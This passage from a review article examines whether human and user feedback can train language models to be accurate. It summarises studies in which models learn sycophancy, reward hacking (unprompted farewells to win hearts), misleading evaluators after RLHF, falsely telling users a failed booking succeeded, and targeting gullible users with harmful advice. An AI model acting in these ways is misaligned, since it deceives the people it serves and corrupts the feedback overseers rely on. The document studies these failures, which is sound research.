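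The filters fail on "gaslight" trolls, who submit only hard-to-recognize unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. Filtering by removal led to a higher error rate than no filtering. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because nobody in the data labels such messages correctly, so there are no correct labels to compare with the trolls' labels.

This weakness also applies to factual corrections, where it is arguably worse. These filters rate users as trustworthy when they agree with what the model has learned from everyone else. If most users believe a popular myth, a user who corrects it looks like a troll. A specialist who writes in only when the model is wrong would have an especially bad record. Ju and colleagues didn't test factual corrections, but it seems safer to judge users who submit them by their accuracy on questions with independently checked answers.

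### Scoring a model on the labels it learned from

Errors in gold labels are hard to notice if the test uses the same kind of labels as the training. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both scored their chatbots automatically in two ways. One was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the gold text. For a gold reply of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}/T},$$

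where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT loss. If training on crowdworkers' replies lowers perplexity on other crowdworkers' replies, the model has become better at predicting what crowdworkers write. That would be just as true if they were all wrong in the same way.

The other score was F1, which measures how many words the model's reply shares with the gold answer. If they share $m$ words and are $n_1$ and $n_2$ words long, F1 is $2m/(n_1+n_2)$. Suppose the gold answer is "Marie Curie. She shared the 1903 physics prize, for research on radioactivity." A reply that copies it but changes the year to 1911 is wrong, yet it shares 11 of 12 words and scores 0.92. The reply "Curie, in 1903, for work on radioactivity" is correct but scores 0.53.

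In Xu and colleagues' results, these scores only loosely track even what workers liked. On familiar tasks, training SeeKeR on corrected replies improved its perplexity from 15.5 to 13.7 but lowered its F1 from 18.2 to 17.8. Yet workers marked more of its replies as good. Human evaluations like this one are better than counting shared words, but the evaluators were crowdworkers too, so a misconception common among crowdworkers could enter the training data and then be marked as good in the evaluation.

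On such a test, a model that learned the truth would lose points wherever the gold labels are wrong. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimizing for scores on flawed benchmarks can reinforce wrong behavior and penalize correct reasoning. To detect the problem, evaluators need some test answers verified by a method that doesn't share the labelers' blind spots.

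## How well do raters recognise a correct answer?

The errors that labelers fail to notice affect their ratings as well as their corrections. A thumbs-up helps make a model more accurate only if the person giving it can tell a true answer from a well-written false one. Most of the direct evidence comes from labelers who chose between two answers or marked single answers right or wrong. Nearly all of it suggests that they are easily misled when the subject is hard.

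### What labelers' choices reward

Much of the later research builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. When asked "Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27%.

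To see whether labelers' preferences could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the labeler's choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big).$$

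Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the regression's weight for that feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature moved an answer's chance of being preferred more than about six percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. These effects add up, so an answer with a six-point advantage on each of two features would be preferred about 62% of the time, and a more truthful answer can lose its advantage by agreeing less with the user's beliefs.

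Users are often right, of course, and then agreeing with them is no fault. The regression alone can't show that labelers prefer agreeable falsehoods.

### Choosing between a myth and its correction

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from "sound can travel through a vacuum" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One reply was true, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. The persuasive reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a reward model.

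When the true reply was only "I don't think that's right" or similar, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because a contradiction with no reasons is a poor answer. When the true reply explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but at the hardest of eight difficulty levels the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

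Crowdworkers then compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They too tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers told them only to choose the better reply, and not to check facts elsewhere. The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no belief of their own to defend, and Sharma and colleagues expected this to make them more reliable than users.

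Misconceptions are "hard" here if Claude 2 gave them a relatively high probability of being true, which is only a rough guide to what people find hard. The labels are also imperfect. The hardest level includes "the Weight Watchers program is sensible and long-standing", which is at least half a matter of opinion, so some apparent failures may be reasonable disagreement.

The researchers also had the Claude 2 reward model choose from 4,096 replies by a model instructed to deceive. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a judge that always chose a truthful reply when there was one. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available.

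### Confident wording

A false answer can persuade people without agreeing with them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers checked about 60 of the answers in each style themselves.

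| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to labelers | According to the researchers | Share of errors labelers can have caught, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the labelers' figure by the researchers', on the generous assumption that every error the labelers marked was real. As the tone became more confident, labelers reported fewer errors while the researchers found more. A company that chose a style by the labelers' reports would have picked the least accurate one. (Cautious answers were often shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong.)

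The researchers knew what they were testing and describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased. With so few answers per style, the percentages could easily be off by several points, but a gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is hard to attribute to chance.

Labelers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the typical worker made more than £13 an hour. That implies the typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers, which is too little time to look up many facts even with access to those sources.

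Overall scores reflect factual accuracy even less. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another score the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Labelers' overall impressions also affected their marks for accuracy. When the researchers substituted an answer to a different question, labelers marked it as less factual, although being off topic did not make its claims less true.

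### When the model has trained to convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge a model's answers before and after the model is trained for approval. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

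The researchers hired 45 evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the best 35 after a trial. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students. Evaluators earned a bonus for correct judgments, so they had a reason to be careful.

They trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model based on earlier judgments of the same task and once with one based on general chat preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each program, to imitate the simple tests that people tend to write. The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three setups, but people's judgments got much worse.

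| Task and training reward | Rise in answers that people approved, in points | Wrong judgments, before and after | False answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Readers with the passage in front of them were wrong more than 40% of the time even before this training, and in one setup the training pushed their error rate above the 50% expected from random guessing. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the newer programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

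The researchers also trained models with a reward for being actually correct. The models' true accuracy rose, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Both kinds of feedback were a single score, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of whether the feedback is true.

The reading experiment had a serious flaw, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of them no longer contained the answer. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. Training could therefore only teach the model to sound correct.

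The critics repeated the training that used general chat preferences, this time with the full passages. True accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. The critics also used a newer model and had it reason step by step, but this setup learned to do little better than chance when given the truncated passages. They didn't have enough computing power to rerun the other setups, and they didn't repeat the tests on people. In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers defend the missing text as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long article either. They add that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software.

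The critique is persuasive about training. A model that can earn approval by being right may well do that, so the study provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But it remains evidence about how well people recognise a correct answer, because its evaluators had the whole passage and still accepted about two-thirds of the false answers once the model argued well.

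### People judging advice about themselves

None of those labelers had asked the question themselves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people in a position closer to a user's, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves as someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

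The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales. The first experiment also varied how human the reply sounded, and the second also varied whether people believed it came from a person or an AI.

| Participants' ratings | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
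| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The advantage in rated quality is about 9–15%. This is modest compared with the effect on people's belief that they were right, but it appeared in all three experiments, and no measured trait made participants significantly less prone to it. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the ratings are more like a thumbs-up, which users also give without seeing a franker reply, than a choice in a preference pair.

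These experiments provide only limited evidence about ratings in practice. People said they would come back, but nobody tracked whether they did. The alternative to a sycophantic reply was a disapproving one, so part of the difference may be dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Conflicts like these have no answer that anyone can look up, so the experiments can't show that users prefer factually wrong answers, such as false dates, to correct ones.

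### Whether people notice the flattery

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that researchers studying sycophancy seldom ask people how they perceive it. They sorted existing studies into five methods of measurement, such as asking the model "Are you sure?" or telling it the user's background, and found none that measured human perception. A model that changes its answer when questioned might be trying to please or might just be unstable, and the test doesn't distinguish the two. They suggest that researchers who haven't asked people should use a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias".

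This objection matters little for factual accuracy. A model that changes its correct answer from 1903 to 1911 because a user objected is wrong whether or not the user feels flattered. It would also be odd to count only the flattery that people notice. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and flattery that people don't notice is presumably the most effective.

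The objection is stronger against the claim that ratings reward flattery because people enjoy it. A warning or better instructions might change users' ratings if they don't notice the flattery, but won't help much if they notice it and like it. Ye and colleagues asked experts which behaviours count as sycophantic, but we can't tell from the experts' answers what ordinary users notice.

### Users compared with labelers

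No study here compares users and labelers on the same answers, so any claim about which group is better at recognising a correct answer is partly guesswork. However, their circumstances differ in ways that should affect how well they judge.

| | Labelers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Often judge subjects they don't know | May know the subject well, or may be asking because they don't |
| Time | Three minutes an answer in the reading task of Wen and colleagues | As long as they like, though often very little |
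| Stake | Pay, sometimes with a bonus for being right | Want an answer that works, and may want to be told they are right |
| Instructions | Anything from a bare "which is better?" to a list of errors to look for | Usually none |
| Sources | Forbidden by Sharma and colleagues, encouraged by Hosking and colleagues | Anything, including trying the answer out |

A user's stake in an answer can make their rating more or less reliable. Someone who runs the code a model has written learns whether it works, and would have an advantage over a labeler who only reads it, though users often approve code before running it. Someone who asks whether they were right to shout at their brother has no comparable test, and would like a particular answer. So users' ratings should be most reliable where they quickly find out whether the answer was right, and least reliable on advice about themselves and on facts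 they have no reason to check.

Labelers with no stake in the answer also mistook confident and agreeable falsehoods for correct answers. Replacing users with labelers therefore removes only one of several sources of error.

### Errors that labelers miss when they correct

Labelers can correct only the errors they notice. If they spot 9% of the errors in confident answers, their corrections can fix at most 9% of them, however well they write.

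There is less evidence from people who were correcting text, but it supports the same conclusion. For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers who had passed a test used the source text to look for factual errors in summaries, explained the errors and edited the summaries. Errors appeared in 71.1% of the summaries. The crowdworkers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was only 0.53 on whether a summary had any factual error, 0.56 on whether it included information missing from the source, and just 0.19 on whether it distorted the source. Two crowdworkers given the same summary would therefore often have corrected different things.

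The harm from a missed error depends on how the feedback is used in training. Suppose a labeler changes 1911 to 1903 in the answer about Marie Curie but leaves "for discovering radium". SFT on the corrected answer would teach the model that false reason, but preference training on the original and the correction would hardly reward it, because it appears in both. A thumbs-up would reward everything in the answer, including the false reason.

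Light corrections also keep the original answer's tone, so in theory they are less likely to teach the model a confident tone than choices between separate answers are. Wen and colleagues asked people only to judge whether answers were right or wrong, and they say more detailed feedback still needs to be tested.

### More judges, better judges

The cheapest remedy for labeling mistakes is to ask more people and take the majority answer. If each labeler independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time. But if a persuasive falsehood lowers each labeler's chance to 45%, the majority will be right only 41% of the time. Voting makes errors more common when most labelers are likely to make the same mistake, so it would help least with popular myths.

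The researchers' checks in the study of confident wording suggest that experts notice more errors, though theoretical physicists still made mistakes in solutions to their own problems. Ordinary labelers can be trained to a high standard, but it takes time. According to *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), new labelers typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on tests about the contents of videos. This training was the project's largest cost and the main reason it stopped at about 4,000 videos. The project also pays reviewers more per batch when the original labeler made more mistakes, which gives them a reason to look for errors. Most people who label chatbot answers get far less training, and judging claims on any subject takes a broader skill than labeling videos.

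Extra time should help too. Three to five untimed readers per question set the answer key for the passages that Wen and colleagues used. However, none of these experiments tested the same people with three minutes and then with thirty minutes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Help from AI

A model can also help the person judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI answers, which made them more accurate. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

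*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports how a model's suggestions affected people's accuracy on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points, while incorrect ones changed it by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points. People adopted 77% of the correct suggestions and 61% of the incorrect ones, so they could barely tell the two apart, which is a skill they would need to correct a model.

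*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger project, which collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight datasets. With the kinds of help it tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Raters can therefore score higher overall while getting worse at the skill that corrections depend on. Jain and colleagues had found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. In this newer and broader test, the methods of combining them improved little on average over the better of the two.

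Critics are models that point out specific errors and leave the person to judge the answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained such critics at OpenAI with RLHF to review code written by models. On naturally occurring errors, labelers preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. False reports matter for corrections because a labeler who believes one may rewrite a line that worked.

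*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) has people judge a model's critiques, then critiques of those critiques. In one test with Chinese university entrance questions in mathematics, the model's answers were right 46.1% of the time. People who assessed its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and those who assessed its critiques reached 56.3%. These gains are small, and a labeler who is right 56% of the time is still a poor source of gold labels.

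Critic models may be more valuable for finding answers that an expert should check. McAleese and colleagues ran their critics on ChatGPT training data that had already been rated "flawless" and found hundreds of errors. Most of those tasks didn't involve code, although the critics had been trained only to review code.

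## What happens when a model is trained on user approval?

If people often approve of confident or agreeable falsehoods, training a model on their approval could teach it to produce more of them. Whether it does depends largely on what else people approve of and what other rewards the developer uses. Companies rarely publish experiments on training models with their own users' approval, but Meta has published a detailed one, and OpenAI has described an update that went wrong.

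### Hearts at Meta

To choose among several kinds of feedback, Han and colleagues checked which ones correlated with new users still being active in their second week. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These correlations don't show that the feedback affected whether users stayed, since someone who already likes a chatbot will probably both leave hearts and come back.

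The reward model learned to predict hearts well, although users left them on only about 0.1% of messages. It scored a reply that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score also tracked changes in the rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95.

The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B. At each step the model wrote four replies, and training favored the one with the best score. The score weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three versions, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

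| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so a 28% rise is a change from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,280. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%.

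The helpfulness score reflects paid labelers' preferences, so its 16% fall suggests that labelers would have liked the replies less. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, and they attribute the fall to a limited amount of training being spread over one more goal. Hearts did tend to conflict with safety, partly because users seldom reward refusals, even appropriate ones. But safety violations rose about as much with a weight of 0.1 on hearts as with a weight of 0.3.

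The most visible change was a bubblier tone, with more exclamation marks. The length of replies barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The version with the heaviest weight also overused sign-offs such as "bye, sending love!" Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The model therefore learned to end conversations that users hadn't finished. One user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

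This is a clear case of reward hacking, but it can't explain much of the rise in hearts. Even if the word "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, using it in 2.8% of replies instead of 0.72% would raise total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% rise presumably came from the warmer tone.

Han and colleagues did not report factual accuracy or sycophancy for any of the three versions. They noticed that users gave some hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style. Training on its scores would therefore do little to improve a model's accuracy. It might reduce accuracy by competing with other goals, but nobody measured that.

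A side experiment suggests that collecting feedback as single clicks wasn't the main problem. The researchers took a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it 1 if the labeler had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting labelers' choices than one trained on the full pairs. Hearts are a weak guide to truth, probably more because of what users reward and the lack of any check than because they are single clicks.

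### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer explanation on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

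OpenAI is more cautious than the people who cite this episode as proof that thumbs-up training causes sycophancy. It attributes the main failure to the combination of changes, which it believes weakened the primary reward that had been "holding sycophancy in check". It says user ratings can sometimes favor more agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It hasn't published a version of the update without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

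It is easy to see how an added reward could have this effect even if the primary reward stayed the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary reward but 1.0 higher on predicted thumbs. If thumbs have a weight of 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.1. If they have a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

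Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's usual automated tests looked good, but none of those tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

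The user test had the same weakness as the reward because both relied on user approval. If a model learns to please people, asking people whether they are pleased will tend to confirm that training worked. In this case, independent evidence came from the testers' unease.

Neither statement includes any measurement of factual accuracy. The episode is evidence about flattery and bad advice in a deployed product, but it is only suggestive about false claims.

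### Which conversations get a thumbs-up

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) drew on more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged those in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments on their behalf or take over personal decisions. Users gave conversations in all three groups a thumbs-up more often than average.

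The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief because of Claude gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted against their own values, or accepted a moral judgment that conflicted with them, gave far fewer. They often expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had drafted. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy usually has no regrets because they don't know that anything has gone wrong.

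This is the most direct evidence here that real approval ratings can reward falsehood, but the data only include people who chose to leave a rating. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply. Someone who strongly believes a conspiracy theory may also be unusually enthusiastic about the chatbot in general.

Users' high ratings for such conversations don't necessarily carry over into training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful agreement or control, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and picked the best answer using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection didn't make harmful answers much more common, even though users seem to prefer them, but it didn't make them much less common either.

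### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Training a model only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with no other check, would be risky to try on the public. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used other language models to simulate users instead. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to the simulated users, who scored its replies. The researchers selected the best- and worst-rated conversations, using a selection fraction of one sixteenth, and trained the model on them as good and bad examples with KTO, a method for unpaired ratings. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

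They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as going back to drugs | To encourage it |
| Help with a booking | Good news, when the user can't see that the booking system has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making the harmful choice | To leave out the risks, so that more users make that choice |
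| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The starting model had already gone through safety training and behaved well in almost all cases, with some exceptions in the advice setting. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds of training. In one booking conversation, the restaurant's system returned an error, but the model told a couple that it had reserved their anniversary table. The simulated user had no way of knowing this was false.

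In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The model could read a stored description of each user, including character traits. It learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible users and give the others suitable advice. For example, a chef told the trained model that he was losing his temper at work and at home. When the description called him independent, the model praised his courage in admitting it. When the description called him gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

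When users judge the answers, a chatbot with a memory can learn which tricks work on which users, because it may know a lot about them. A model judged by labelers usually knows nothing about them, so it can only learn tricks that work on labelers in general.

Mixing public safety data into the training helped less than the researchers expected. Even when this made up 75% of the data, harmful behavior in the therapy setting fell only a little. The model did look safer on a standard sycophancy test, scoring 0.06, compared with 0.14 before any of this training. But the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored 0.13, so the test would not have detected the targeting.

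The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the model could still learn to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began to discourage people from booking at all. It warned one user that a film festival's subtitles could be tiring, without mentioning that the ticket system had failed.

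The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of users who reward harm. It can't show how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm. The result with 2% also depends on the model being able to recognize these users, and it had slightly more trouble doing so in some follow-up tests with subtler clues.

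### Satisfied shoppers and false claims

The clearest measurements of factual accuracy come from a simulated shop. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had small Llama models advise shoppers choosing among three products. The assistant could see a table of the products' features, while the shopper could see at most their prices. A larger Llama model played the shopper and, after each pair of conversations, chose the one it preferred. Training on 10,000 of these preferences made shoppers more satisfied with the assistant but led them to make worse purchases.

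In a follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what the trained assistant told shoppers about the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios. They varied what the assistant knew about the feature the shopper wanted. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had that feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
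| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information is missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant became slightly more accurate when the truth was good news and much less accurate otherwise. Across the three equally sized groups, the share of claims that matched the information it had fell from about 71% to 44%. During the same training, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%.

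The researchers also asked whether the assistant had lost track of the facts. They put each question to it separately as multiple choice and took the probability $p$ that it gave to "true" as its belief. With $y = 1$ if it told the shopper that the claim was true and $y = 0$ if it said false, they defined

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. (It would also be 0 for a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed, so the sign of $r$ matters too.) Training raised the index by 0.285. The assistant's beliefs remained fairly accurate, but its claims depended on them less.

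A multiple-choice probability is only a rough measure of belief, but the result weakens one argument for choosing corrections over ratings, which is that corrections supply missing facts. This assistant often had access to the fact and still claimed the opposite. Adding facts to its training data wouldn't help much, because it needed a reward for reporting them.

After training, the assistant also made more true but misleading statements, which a fact-check would not catch. For example, it praised an investment fund's past returns without mentioning the fund's risks. Each such answer lowered the value of the shopper's decision by 0.49 points before training and 0.89 points after, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

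These results come from small models, one kind of task and artificial raters. Training in the shop increased misleading language by only about 4–10% on general questions to assistants and on political questions. The shop also gives a dishonest assistant an unusual advantage, because the shopper rates the conversation before the product arrives.

### Ratings after the consequences

The *RLHS* experiments tested an obvious remedy, which is to wait for the outcome before asking for a rating. Let $U(s)$ be the value to the shopper if the true state of things is $s$. A rating given straight after the conversation reflects

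$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the shopper now believes. The assistant can raise this value by changing $b$, without changing anything about the product. A rating given afterward reflects

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)],$$

where $P$ describes how things really turn out.

Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the resolution a shopper needs. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so the true expected value is −0.6. If the assistant persuades the shopper that the chance is 90%, the expected value appears to be 0.8. Training on the apparent value rewards the assistant for this persuasion, while training on the true value penalizes it.

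Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the shopper's needs, and the simulated shopper gave feedback only after that. The model that simulates the outcome can make mistakes, but the assistant can't influence them as long as that model isn't given the sales conversation.

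They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 real people, 100 for each. One version had been trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants chose whether to buy a product and rated the assistant out of five. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements and were allowed to return it. Finally, all participants rated the assistant again.

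| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' first rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of their decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same first ratings, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. First ratings correlated significantly with the value of people's decisions for the assistant trained on outcomes, but not for the one trained on immediate approval.

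Both versions were trained on simulated preferences, and the main difference was whether the rater knew the outcome. The experiment therefore comes close to isolating the effect of that knowledge, which was large. Approval ratings are a far better training signal for accuracy when the rater has seen the outcome than when the rater has only seen the model's answer.

The effects outside the shop were smaller. On a set of hallucination tests, the average score was 0.44 for the untrained model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on outcomes. On a sycophancy measure where lower is better, the scores were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667, in the same order. Training on immediate ratings therefore made the assistant much less truthful about products but hardly changed its general tendency to hallucinate or agree with users.

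Many questions, such as the date of a Nobel Prize, have no such clear outcome. The Claude ratings suggest another problem, because people who had adopted false beliefs mostly stayed happy with them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it will help less with falsehoods they keep believing.

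### Tone, sycophancy and accuracy

These experiments measured different things, and it is easy to treat a finding about one as a finding about another.

| Evidence | Whose approval | Tone | Sycophancy | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Real users | Much warmer | No measure | No measure |
| GPT-4o update | Real users, along with other changes | More flattering | Rose, by OpenAI's account | No measure |
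| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users with instructions to reward harm | No separate measure | Rose sharply | False claims about bookings |
| *RLHS* and *Machine Bullshit* | Simulated shoppers | More empty rhetoric | Hardly changed on a general test | Fell sharply in the shop, hardly at all on general tests |

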